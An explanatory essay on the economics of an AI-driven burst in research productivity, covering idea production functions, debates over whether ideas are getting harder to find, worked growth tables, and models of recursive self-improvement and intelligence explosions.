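# What a Sudden AI-Driven Jump in Research Output Would Do to Economies and the Balance of Power

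## What research productivity is and what would count as a burst

Research productivity is the amount of technological progress that a given amount of research effort yields. Economists have measured it for whole countries, industries and single products, and many find a long decline, in which the number of researchers keeps rising while growth stays about the same. Artificial intelligence (AI) could reverse that decline, perhaps abruptly. If AI systems took over a large part of scientific work within a few years, research might produce results several times faster than before. A burst is a sudden, large rise in the rate at which research produces results, whether or not it lasts.

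### Why growth rests on ideas

Most goods are rival, meaning that one person's use of them leaves less for everyone else. Two people cannot type on the same laptop at once, and a surgeon cannot spend the same hour on two patients. Ideas are nonrival. Once someone has designed a vaccine, any number of factories can use the design at the same time. These examples come from Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a talk in which the Stanford economist Charles Jones calls ideas "infinitely usable". The insight that ideas are nonrival goes back to Paul Romer, who won a Nobel prize in 2018. Owners can still use patents or secrecy to keep others from using an idea, which gives firms a reason to pay for research.

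If a country doubles its workers and its machines, it can run a second copy of every factory from the same blueprints, so output doubles and income per person stays the same. Adding machines alone cannot raise income per person much for long, because a worker's second laptop adds less than the first and the third adds almost nothing. Better blueprints help every worker at once, and a larger workforce does not dilute the gain. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and it keeps growing only if people keep finding new ones.

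Nobody can count ideas, so economists infer the state of technology from what an economy produces. Total factor productivity (TFP, or A) is output per unit of combined labour and capital. Economists estimate its growth by subtracting the growth that extra labour and capital account for from the growth of output. If output grows 3% in a year, capital grows 3% and earns a third of income, and labour grows 1% and earns the other two thirds, then inputs account for about 1.7 points of growth and TFP has grown about 1.3%. Because TFP is a remainder, it also includes the effects of changes in management and regulation, and errors in the statistics.

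### The idea production function

The models that economists use to study AI and research treat growth in A as the product of research. The rule linking the two is the idea production function:

g = q · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here g is the yearly growth rate of A. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, uses a rule of the same form to estimate how much a large population of AI researchers could add.

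Research effort, S, is the effective number of researchers. The OECD points out that this differs from a headcount because research budgets also buy equipment and materials. Economists usually divide total spending on research and development (R&D) by the wage of a highly skilled worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. AI systems that do a researcher's work would also count towards S.

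The duplication parameter, λ, determines how much adding researchers at a given moment speeds up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. λ falls below 1 when researchers repeat one another's work or spend time keeping up with it. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) models a community in which each researcher either makes an advance or absorbs the advances of others, and a larger community has to do more absorbing. In this model, the rate of progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers, so λ is 0.5. Quadrupling the number of researchers therefore doubles the rate of progress and halves the progress per researcher.

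Diminishing returns, β, measure how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. At β = 0, ideas get no harder to find, and a fixed number of researchers can sustain growth indefinitely. With β above 0, the same number of researchers produces less and less growth. Research efficiency, q, covers everything else that makes researchers more or less effective, such as better instruments, and naturally includes AI that works as a tool. A burst multiplies q by some factor k. AI that adds researchers has the same effect. With λ at 0.5, for example, ten times as many effective researchers is equivalent to a k of about 3.2.

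The rule also gives the returns to research effort, r. Growth holds steady when the boost from rising effort exactly offsets the drag from harder ideas, which happens when g equals λ/β times the growth rate of S. The ratio λ/β is r. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper on AI that improves AI, derives the same ratio as the growth of technology divided by the growth of research effort. It warns that this equality is exact only while growth is steady, and that a burst could end that steadiness.

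### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) makes this framework measurable by defining research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. If ideas stayed equally easy to find, this ratio would stay constant. The paper uses TFP growth for the whole United States economy, and growth in such things as crop yields and life expectancy for narrower cases.

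A well-known example of falling research productivity is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, or growth of roughly 35% a year. Sustaining that rate now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen by the same factor.

For the economy as a whole, research effort grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015, but TFP growth did not rise. Bloom and colleagues estimate β by dividing the growth of effort by the growth of technology. They get 3.1, which implies TFP growth of about 1.4% a year. At that value, each doubling of TFP means the next 1% of growth takes between eight and nine times as much research effort. The same calculation for chips gives a β of only about 0.2, because density rose so much faster than effort, so each doubling of density raises the effort needed for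 the next 1% gain by about 15%. Research productivity fell steeply in chips because density doubled about twenty times, whereas in the wider economy it fell because each improvement made the next so much harder.

The estimate of 3.1 for β assumes that λ is 1. Data on steady growth can identify only the ratio of λ to β, r, which is about 0.32, so λ = 0.5 with β = 1.55 would fit the record equally well. The value of β matters for a burst because the boost to growth from a jump in q fades at a rate that depends on β but not on λ.

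*Below the Surface* (2026) challenges the finding by noting that chips are an odd example, since factory costs rise exponentially as devices shrink and dimensions are now close to the size of atoms. That is fair for recent years, but the number of researchers was already climbing long before the atomic limit came near. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the use of constant exponential growth as the benchmark. A given percentage is a larger absolute gain in a richer economy, so "harder" depends partly on the units. But whatever the units, holding growth at its usual rate has taken ever more researchers, as Jones stresses.

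Others doubt that the number of researchers is a good measure of research effort. Ekerdt and Wu, whom Noah Smith quotes in his newsletter Noahpinion, argue that the research sector drew in less able people as it expanded, which lowered average ability by 37% to 53%. Such a fall would explain a roughly twofold drop in measured productivity. Effort growing at 4.3% a year doubles roughly every sixteen years, so over eight decades a twofold drop accounts for part of the decline but probably not most of it. The blog Nintil points to a 2020 study by Boeing and Hünermund that applied the method outside the United States and found a similar result.

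The objection with the most data behind it comes from Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They argue that Bloom's method assumes ideas turn into growth one for one, so anything else that slows growth, such as regulation or weaker competition, makes ideas appear harder to find. They add that the method can fit any record by picking a new β for each sector and period. They instead measure the link from research to ideas separately from the link from ideas to growth, using Census records on American firms from 1977 to 2021 matched to patents.

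R&D tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, which is the familiar pattern. But patents per dollar of R&D rose. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its R&D by 1% went on to win about 0.26% more patents, and by the 2010s about 0.48% more. The link between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken either. Instead, the growth that firms had in common, after allowing for their own patents, declined. Fort and colleagues suspect that firms now learn less from one another's ideas. Marginal Revolution's blog post *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Ando, Bessen and Wang, which also finds that returns to R&D in manufacturing rose between 1976 and 2018, while R&D went out of date faster.

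Fort and colleagues concede that patents are only some of the ideas that matter, and their estimates are correlations. Part of the conflict is about definitions. If β lies between 0 and 1, each researcher produces a growing flow of new ideas, but the growth rate per researcher still falls because the stock of ideas grows faster than that flow. Rising patents per dollar therefore fit a β in this range quite well, but they fit a β of 3.1 badly unless the typical patent has come to matter much less.

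The two views disagree about what would limit a burst. If Bloom is right, faster research would use up the easier ideas sooner and the gain would fade. If Fort is right, discovery is going reasonably well and something between ideas and output holds growth down, so faster discovery would not remove that obstacle.

### Three shapes of burst

Rearranging the idea production function makes the possible shapes easy to see. A^β grows each year by β · q · S^λ, so it is a running total of all past research, with each year's effort weighted by that year's efficiency. Jones similarly says that the stock of knowledge depends on the cumulative number of people who have searched for ideas.

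A lasting one-time jump makes the total accumulate k times as fast from then on. An example would be AI that permanently makes every researcher five times as effective and then improves no further. Growth rises sharply at first, then falls back towards its old rate as technology advances and new ideas get harder to find, but the level of technology stays permanently above the path it would have followed. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in their book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, reach the same result for a one-time rise in the share of research tasks that machines perform, provided that the tasks left to people remain essential. If β were 0, the growth rate would stay higher permanently. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a rule in which ideas are not exhausted and growth depends on the logarithm of S, so each tenfold increase in researchers adds the same amount to the growth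 rate.

In a temporary jump, q returns to its old value after some years, perhaps because AI has worked through the problems that suit it. The burst then adds a fixed amount to a total that keeps growing, so it matters less over time. For example, with λ = 1, β = 3.1 and effort growing 4.3% a year throughout, a tenfold jump that lasts five years leaves TFP about 38% above its old path when the jump ends and about 6% above it fifty years later. The discoveries remain in use, but researchers would have made most of them anyway by then, and growth is below normal in the meantime. For the first few years, nobody could tell a temporary jump from a lasting one by looking at growth figures alone.

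A jump in research output feeds itself when the results increase the capacity to do more research, as when AI automates AI research. If machines do all the work and their effective number rises in proportion to A, then A replaces S and the rule becomes g = q · A^(λ−β). As technology advances, growth speeds up if λ exceeds β, meaning r is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1. The economy-wide estimate of r is 0.32, far below 1, but the value for AI research may differ, just as β for chips differs from β for the whole economy. Aghion and colleagues show that when capital replaces people in every research task, the equations can produce infinite income in finite time, a result that reflects the model's limits more than the behavior of any real economy.

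### Three things called output

"Research output" can mean papers and proofs, technologies that people can use, or income. AI may greatly increase the number of papers and proofs without raising the other two much. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), the literature has at least five ways of measuring research productivity, and they do not move together. The paper also discusses Kapoor and Narayanan's "production-progress gap", in which the number of publications has grown by orders of magnitude over a century while measures of breakthroughs have flattened. They expect AI to widen the gap if it speeds up writing without reducing the other obstacles to progress.

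One of Smith's examples shows the gap between the first stage and the second. OpenAI set thousands of AI agents to work out how disrupting particular genes affects cells in the mouse brain, a job its team thought would take people months to a year. The agents produced explanations and leads that biologists must still test by experiment. There is also a gap between a usable technology and higher income. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen more than five-millionfold, from about $2.7 billion for the first to under $500 for a research-grade sequence today, but national TFP figures show no remotely comparable change. Among the patenting firms that Fort and colleagues follow, growth in patents predicts just over a quarter of sales growth between 1977 and 2017.

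Smith expects a golden age of science but writes that it is "far too early to tell" how much AI will raise TFP growth. The claim that AI will pack a century of progress into a decade means something different for each kind of output. In the idea production function, g is TFP growth, so a tenfold rise in papers does not by itself make k equal to ten.

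## What a one-time jump in research productivity does to growth

A burst that multiplies research efficiency by ten initially makes technology grow ten times as fast. How long the extra growth lasts depends on β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The two best-known models of research-driven growth assume different values for β, so one predicts that a lasting jump in q speeds up growth permanently, while the other predicts only a temporary increase.

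### Two models of long-run growth

Paul Romer's 1990 model sets β at 0 and λ at 1, which reduces the idea production function to g = q · S. Each discovery helps researchers make the next one by just enough to keep ideas from getting harder to find, so a permanent increase in q or S raises growth permanently. In the model, an economy with twice as many researchers grows twice as fast forever, which economists call a scale effect.

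Charles Jones's *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995) checked that prediction against the record. American growth rates show no large, lasting changes, so if the model were right, research effort should show none either, unless something else happened to offset it. But Jones notes that the number of scientists and engineers in research grew exponentially, rising more than fivefold in the United States after the early 1950s. Under Romer's rule, that should have raised a 2% growth rate to 10%.

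*R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) changed Romer's model to fit these facts. In the notation used here, the change lets β be greater than 0. Steady growth then equals r times the growth rate of research effort, and q drops out of the formula. Firms still produce growth by paying for research, but the long-run rate depends only on things that economic policy rarely affects, above all population growth. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. In this model, a lasting rise in q has a level effect rather than the growth effect it has in Romer's model.

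*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same result in a fuller model, where the economy also accumulates capital and pays for research out of its output. Research efficiency, the savings rate and the share of workers in research affect the long-run level of technology but not its growth rate.

### The path after the jump

Because A^β is a running total of past research, the path after a jump is easy to work out. Suppose technology has been growing at a normal rate g₀ when q rises k-fold and stays there. Some years later, part of the running total dates from before the jump and is unchanged. The rest is k times as large as it would have been. On the normal path the total grows at β · g₀ a year, so after t years the older part makes up a share e^(−β·g₀·t) of what the total would normally be. Let R be the level of technology relative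 to the old path. Then:

R^β = k − (k − 1) · e^(−β·g₀·t)

g = g₀ · k / R^β

At t = 0, R is 1 and growth is k times its normal rate. As t increases, the older part shrinks towards zero, so R^β approaches k and growth returns to g₀. Technology ends up k^(1/β) times as high as it would have been without the jump.

Suppose β is 3.1, as in Bloom, with λ = 1, normal growth of 1% a year and k = 10. The value of k is only an illustration. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) shows how slow research tasks can keep the immediate speed-up far below AI's advantage at the tasks it does well. After ten years, 73% of the normal total dates from before the jump, so R^β is 0.73 + 0.27 × 10, or about 3.4. Growth is then 10% divided by 3.4, or 2.9% a year.

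| Years after the jump | TFP growth per year | Technology relative to the old path | Years of normal progress since the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 7.8% | 1.08 | 9 |
| 5 | 4.4% | 1.31 | 32 |
| 10 | 2.9% | 1.48 | 49 |
| 20 | 1.9% | 1.70 | 73 |
| 50 | 1.2% | 1.96 | 117 |
| Long run | 1.0% | 2.10 | years elapsed + 74 |

Growth drops steeply at first because fast growth makes ideas harder to find sooner. At a β of 3.1, a 25% rise in technology doubles the research needed for each further 1%. That rise would take more than twenty years at normal growth, but after the jump it takes about three, and growth halves before the end of the fourth year. Half of the total gain comes in the first decade and the rest over the following century.

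A tenfold jump therefore delivers about 49 years of normal progress in its first decade, roughly half of what "ten times faster" suggests. Larger jumps bring diminishing returns. A fivefold jump delivers 33 years of progress in the decade, and a hundredfold jump delivers 117. Achieving a century of progress in the decade takes a k of about 58, so technology would initially grow 58% a year.

These figures are for total factor productivity. Income per person rises further, because better technology makes it worthwhile to build more machines and buildings. In the model of Le Van and colleagues, where capital earns a third of income, a 2.1-fold rise in technology eventually triples output. They also find that a richer economy spends more on research, which adds to the gain. If a 1% rise in research spending produces 0.3% more new ideas, the final multiple for technology rises from 2.1 to about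 2.4.

Le Van and colleagues question whether the path is as smooth as the formula implies. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, technology can overshoot its long-run path, stall while old knowledge goes out of date, and then surge again. But with β at 3.1, and leaving aside the effect of research budgets, this would require nearly two thirds of the stock of knowledge to be new every year. Even in the first year of the tenfold burst, the share is under a tenth. They themselves call their unstable cases a theoretical stress test.

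### If growth stayed high for good

In Romer's model, the same tenfold jump gives 10% growth in every later year, so the first decade brings exactly a century of normal progress. After fifty years, technology would be about 90 times as high as on the old path, against just under twice as high in Jones's model. Over the first year, technology rises about 9% in Jones's model and about 10.5% in Romer's, a difference that ordinary errors in productivity statistics would hide. By the fifth year, growth would be 4.4% in Jones's model and 10% in Romer's, which would be hard to miss.

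Research effort has risen for a long time while growth has stayed flat, which is strong evidence against Romer's version, but there is more than one way to repair it. Some economists keep β at 0 and assume that a larger economy makes more kinds of product. Its extra researchers spread across more lines of work, so each line gets no more researchers than before. Growth then depends on researchers per product, and the scale effect disappears. But a lasting jump in q still raises growth permanently, because it makes every line of research more productive.

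This second repair is the best case for a permanent growth effect. But Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity within single products, which counts against it because a growing variety of goods cannot explain that decline. Even the evidence from chips, which have a low β, fits a growth boost that fades very slowly, not one that never fades.

The statistical tests of scale effects are weaker evidence. Luintel and Pourpourides (2026), in *New results and a model of scale effects on growth*, report a consensus that such effects are absent in mature industrial economies and may be present in emerging ones. They object that the usual test can produce spurious results because it relates a growth rate, which has no trend, to the amount of R&D, which has a strong one. Jones's argument does not depend on a regression, only on the observation that research effort multiplied several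 times over while growth did not.

In the semi-endogenous model, growth can stay higher if q keeps rising. To hold growth at 10% a year in the worked example, research efficiency would have to jump tenfold and then keep growing at about 28% a year, for a total increase of more than 160-fold over the decade. Aghion and colleagues describe a version in which AI takes over a fixed fraction of the remaining human research tasks every year. Human researchers then work on fewer and fewer tasks, so the number per task grows exponentially even if the total stays constant, and long-run growth is permanently higher.

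### If the jump ends after ten years

Suppose instead that the jump is temporary, and q returns to its old value after ten years in the worked example. Technology is then 48% above its old path, and each further 1% improvement takes 3.4 times as much research as it otherwise would. With researchers back at their old efficiency, growth drops from 2.9% a year to about 0.3%, which is the old 1% rate divided by 3.4.

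Growth recovers slowly from there, taking 28 years to get back to 0.5%, half the normal rate. Meanwhile, the lead over the old path shrinks from 48% to 14% after fifty years and to about 3% after a hundred.

A government or investor looking only at the growth figures for this period would see a collapse, as ten years of growth averaging 5% gave way to a generation of the slowest growth in modern times. But people would still be richer throughout than they would have been without the burst.

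### How much depends on β and λ

λ does not affect the path after a jump in q, so the next table changes only β and keeps the tenfold jump and 1% normal growth. In each row, research effort grows at the rate needed for that normal growth.

| β | Growth after ten years | Years of normal progress in the first decade | Final level relative to the old path | Jump needed for a century in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
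| 3.1 | 2.9% | 49 | 2.1 | 58 |
| 2.4 | 3.4% | 55 | 2.6 | 37 |
| 1.55 | 4.4% | 64 | 4.4 | 22 |
| 1 | 5.4% | 72 | 10 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 8.5% | 92 | 100,000 | 11 |
| 0 (Romer) | 10% | 100 | no limit | 10 |

Across the β values in the table, the effect in the first decade varies by a factor of two, but the final level varies enormously. Most of the argument over β is therefore about the distant future. At β = 0.2, the estimate for chips, the level effect would take many centuries to arrive in full, and people living through it couldn't tell it from permanently faster growth. That estimate comes from a single, unusually fast-moving technology, so it is weak evidence about the whole economy.

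For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues also try a λ of 0.75, which lowers β from 3.1 to 2.4. The evidence on λ is thin. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, cites Jones and Williams's *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (1999) for a λ above 0.5, and the model of innovation and assimilation in the last section gives 0.5. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that λ could be closer to 1 for AI. Ekerdt and Wu attribute about half of the apparent duplication among human researchers to falling average ability as the profession expanded, and copies of an AI system would not get less able as their number grew. The argument is sensible, but copies of one system might also have the same ideas, which would lower λ.

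Suppose the burst comes from ten times as many researchers, with q unchanged. Growth then jumps by a factor of 10^λ, and the final level of technology rises by a factor of 10^(λ/β), or 10^r. With r at about 0.32, technology ends up about 2.1 times as high whatever λ is. But it gets there more slowly if λ is lower, meaning that researchers duplicate more of each other's work. With r held fixed, the first decade brings 49 years of normal progress if λ is 1, 39 years if λ is 0.75, and 27 years if λ is 0.5.

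Fort and colleagues' patent figures fit a β between 0 and 1, which favors the lower rows of the table. If their account is right, those rows apply to inventions, but less certainly to income.

Normal growth may not be a steady 1% either. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, argues that American growth has run well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years because people became better educated, talent and capital were better used, and a rising share of the world's workers did research. None of these trends can continue forever. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, had already concluded that the economy was far from its steady state. If growth in research effort slowed to 0.5% a year, an r of 0.32 would imply long-run growth of about 0.16%.

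This hardly affects the first years of a burst. In the worked example, the first decade would bring as much progress as 46 years at today's rate, compared with 49 if effort kept growing steadily. But growth would then fall towards 0.16%, well below its initial 1%. Anyone comparing growth before and after the burst would conclude that AI had done lasting damage, even though growth would have slowed without it.

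### The argument for a century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably pack a century of technological progress into ten years. They expect research effort to multiply every year rather than jump once. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the number of AI systems of a given ability that companies can run has been growing about 25-fold a year, because running costs fall roughly tenfold and the available computing power grows 2.5-fold. They expect AI to contribute as much to research as all human researchers combined within two decades. After that, AI's growth rate will mostly determine how fast total research effort grows.

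Their conservative scenario starts at that point. In it, companies can no longer train larger models, and AI research does not speed itself up. Even so, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, because algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient and computing power doubles each year. Over the decade, research effort increases ten-million-fold.

They put this through the idea production function with λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and normal growth of 1.25% a year. They calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade requires research effort to grow at least 600-fold. Their conservative scenario far exceeds this, and they report that it would raise technology about fiftyfold, equivalent to more than 300 years of normal progress.

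Their arithmetic is broadly right but somewhat generous. The fiftyfold figure matches a calculation that makes ideas harder to find only once a year, which overstates progress when technology grows by half in a year. If ideas get harder to find continuously, technology rises 33-fold, or about 280 years of progress. This correction also raises the research effort needed to fit a century of progress into the decade. If effort grows at a steady rate from its normal level, it has to rise about 2,700-fold over the decade. If the whole increase comes on the first day, about 200-fold is enough, because every year benefits from it. With λ at 0.5 and β at 1.6, which fit the same growth record, steadily growing effort would have to rise about 27,000-fold.

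All of these numbers are far below ten million, so the conclusion holds under changes in λ and β that are consistent with the historical record. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that the century of progress would still happen if AI capabilities grew at about half the pace they conservatively assume. Half the pace on a logarithmic scale is a 3,200-fold rise, slightly more than the 2,700-fold rise required.

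The gain would continue after the decade ends. Even if effort then went back to growing at 4% a year, the second decade would bring another 90 years of progress, and technology would settle about 400 years ahead of its normal path.

The weak points are the assumptions about what counts as research effort and how far the formula can be extrapolated. The first is that thinking can substitute for everything else research needs. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for laboratories and physical work by giving thinking a weight of 0.7 in research and physical inputs 0.3, and they raise the required growth in AI effort to 10,000-fold to compensate. With physical inputs fixed at today's level and ideas getting harder continuously, the same weights imply closer to 80,000-fold. The scenario meets that requirement too, but only because the weighting lets enough thinking make up for any shortage of equipment.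 If some experiments are indispensable and slow, no amount of thinking would be enough.

The second assumption is that λ stays the same at any scale, so that doubling research effort raises research output by the same proportion whether effort has grown twentyfold or ten-million-fold. The estimates of λ and β come from a period in which the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold over ninety years, but the scenario applies them to a ten-million-fold rise over ten years. The work that researchers can do in parallel may run out before effort reaches that scale, leaving experiments that have to be done one after another.

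MacAskill and Moorhouse try this themselves using the logarithmic rule from the last section, and credit the point to the economist Phil Trammell. Under that rule, each tenfold increase in effort adds about 2.6 percentage points to growth. A ten-million-fold increase brings growth to 19.6% a year, more than ten times the 1.5% they treat as normal. They concede that the case is no longer clear, especially if ideas also get harder to find.

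The concession matters more than it first appears to. Growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade, when all the extra effort is in place. If effort rises fivefold each year, growth averages about 10.5% over the ten years, and the decade brings about 70 years of normal progress. Under the pessimistic rule, which adds back a β of 2.4, that falls to about 35 years, still more than three times the normal pace. So whether AI delivers a century of progress in a decade depends mainly on how useful additional researchers remain when there are already millions of times more of them than today, and there is no historical data on that.

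## When faster research speeds up research itself

MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario assumes that AI systems that do research do not speed up the development of AI itself. Without that assumption, better AI does better research on AI, which produces still better AI.

AI can improve through better chips or through better software, which includes algorithms, data and training methods. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on software because its improvements feed back into research faster. A developer can use an improved system for research almost at once, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. The paper's 22 authors include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies trying to automate AI research.

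### When the loop accelerates

Let A stand for software quality, the amount of useful work a developer gets from a given stock of chips. If AI does all the research, a 1% rise in A acts like 1% more researchers. By the definition of r, 1% more research effort eventually raises A by r%. That gain acts like another r% more researchers, which raises A by a further r²%. If r is 0.5, the rounds shrink and the total gain approaches 2%, including the initial 1%. If r is 1.5, each round is larger than the one before, so the acceleration sustains itself without new staff or chips from outside.

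The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, but it would not follow if r were below 1.

Partial automation weakens the loop. If AI does a share f of research and people do the rest, a 1% improvement in AI raises total research effort by only about f%. The condition then becomes f · r > 1. The economy-wide r of 0.32 is too low even when f is 100%, so acceleration would require a field with a higher r or several loops that reinforce one another.

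### Adding the loops together

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) examines growth with several feedback loops. The amount of research AI can do is the product of software quality, chip quality and the number of chips, so a gain in any of these gives every field of research more AI labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* presents the paper's general condition using a table of how strongly each technology or stock of capital speeds up the growth of every other. Growth accelerates by itself if the table's dominant eigenvalue is above 1. The eigenvalue is roughly the factor by which an improvement grows each time it passes around the whole network.

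When AI does the same share f of the research on software and on hardware, the condition reduces to a sum:

f · (r for software + r for hardware) > 1

Davidson and colleagues use a β of 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for the economy as a whole. With λ at 1, r is 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for general technology. Dividing 1 by the total gives the thresholds.

| Where AI does the work | Combined strength of the loops at full automation | Share of tasks AI must do |
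|---|---|---|
| Software research only | 1 | 100% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| All research and ordinary production | 7.3 to 8 | 13% |

The last row adds the loops that run through the rest of the economy. AI raises output both directly and by improving general technology, and the extra output pays for more chips. A simple calculation gives these loops a strength of 1.3, or about 2 if the extra output also pays for ordinary machines and buildings. The threshold is then 13% or 14%, and Davidson and colleagues put it at 13%.

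These thresholds are very low, almost entirely because of hardware's r of 5, which comes from the long record of Moore's Law. If β for future chips were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the threshold for software and hardware together would rise from 17% to 33%. The software loop contributes little by itself, since its r of 1 is exactly on the borderline.

The calculation also assumes that the automated share of research keeps the same weight in total output however cheap AI labour becomes, which means an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1. If σ is below 1, the tasks left to people matter more and more, and the feedback loop weakens as it runs. Chan and colleagues conclude from the paper that automation can still produce an explosion if it spreads to the remaining tasks quickly enough. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

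### How large r is for software

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's 2025 estimates of r, which are based on the history of three subfields of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide: 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last interval excludes values below 1, at which the loop would fade.

They work out what such values would mean if AI did all the research. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so the growth rate of software quality, A, is proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of A makes growth about 31% faster, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace for training efficiency. After eight and a half doublings, which take about 17 months, software is about 370 times better and progress is ten times as fast as today.

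The tenfold figure is the speed reached at the end of the 17 months. Eight and a half doublings would take a little over three years at today's pace, so progress over the whole period averages only a bit more than twice today's pace.

The arithmetic leaves out any immediate gain from automation. Chan and colleagues estimate that gain separately by dividing the amount of text OpenAI's chips can generate in a day by the amount an AI model generates to do a day of a researcher's work. They get the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert needs no more computing power than today's systems.

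The result depends heavily on λ. Ho and Whitfill's average β of 1.01 is almost the same as the value Davidson and colleagues use, and all the acceleration comes from a λ of 1.40. A λ above 1 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which Jones's growth theory rules out. With λ at 1 and the same β, r is 0.99 and the tenfold speed-up disappears.

A likely reason for the high λ, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, is that computing power grew rapidly alongside the number of researchers. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips, and r would be lower if the stock of chips stayed fixed. The estimates also measure the number of researchers by how many people publish papers in a field, a count that can be too high or too low. But r could also be higher than estimated. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers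 make after a model's main training run, such as better use of tools. A headcount also misses that more capable AI might do things that no number of weaker researchers could.

An r only slightly above 1 would not produce a dramatic speed-up. With λ at 1.1 and β at 1, research would take about five years to become ten times faster, and software would have to become ten billion times better in that time. Physical limits would probably end the process first. A fast loop requires an r above 1, but how far above 1 matters nearly as much.

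### Whether growth can become infinite

In one of Davidson and colleagues' simulations, the economy takes about six years to reach a singularity, a date at which the equations give infinite output. The equation Chan and colleagues use reaches one at about 19 months, two months after progress becomes ten times as fast. Nobody takes the infinity literally, but it matters whether these models describe the years before it well.

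Such models hold λ and β fixed however far technology advances. They also assume that every improvement goes back into research the instant it occurs. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the second assumption creates the singularity. In practice, feedback comes in rounds, in which a developer designs a system, trains it and uses it to work on the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

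If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total is also finite, however quickly the additions grow. A singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a limited time, so the time per round has to shrink towards zero, and quickly. Ord's example is a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which faster computers speed up the digital researchers who design the next computers. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one and the third half a year, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But building a new generation of chips takes some minimum time, so the doubling time can't keep halving forever.

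Growth can be faster than exponential without a singularity. For instance, if each round squares the level of capability, its number of digits doubles every round. Ord concludes that a strong feedback loop normally produces this kind of growth rather than a singularity.

Once progress is ten times as fast, software doubles every two weeks, but a large training run can take three months or more. If each generation of AI researchers had to wait three months for its successor, the same 370-fold improvement would take a little over two years instead of 17 months. Progress would start more slowly, but the next round would still make software about five times better. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that can go.

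### Is the loop strong enough now?

The estimates above describe what would happen after AI takes over all the research. Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and his co-authors study the present in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They measure AI capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1.

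- The return to research is r for the algorithms behind AI. These algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, and both staff and computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled, so they set it at 1.
- The response of capabilities to algorithms is how many index points better algorithms add. On past data, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points, which gives a value of 6.5 in their units.
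- The response of research to capabilities is how much one more index point raises research effort. They have almost no direct evidence on this, so they solve for the value that would make the product equal to 1.

One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

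To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and his co-authors look at Anthropic between February 2025, when it released its coding agent, and mid-2026. Its best models gained 16 points in that time. At the start, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering, and one found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. By the end, Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, short of the 15% threshold, which would have required a more than ninefold gain.

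The 9% is probably too high for research as a whole. Cunningham and his co-authors consider the fourfold figure an overestimate, and it covers only people's work, while research also needs computing power. One estimate they cite puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If people's work accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in that work gives a research gain of only about 3% per point.

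But an average may not show a recent rise. If all the benefit had come from the last eight of the 16 points, the recent figure would be 19% a point, above the threshold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* itself says the response is likely to be increasing.

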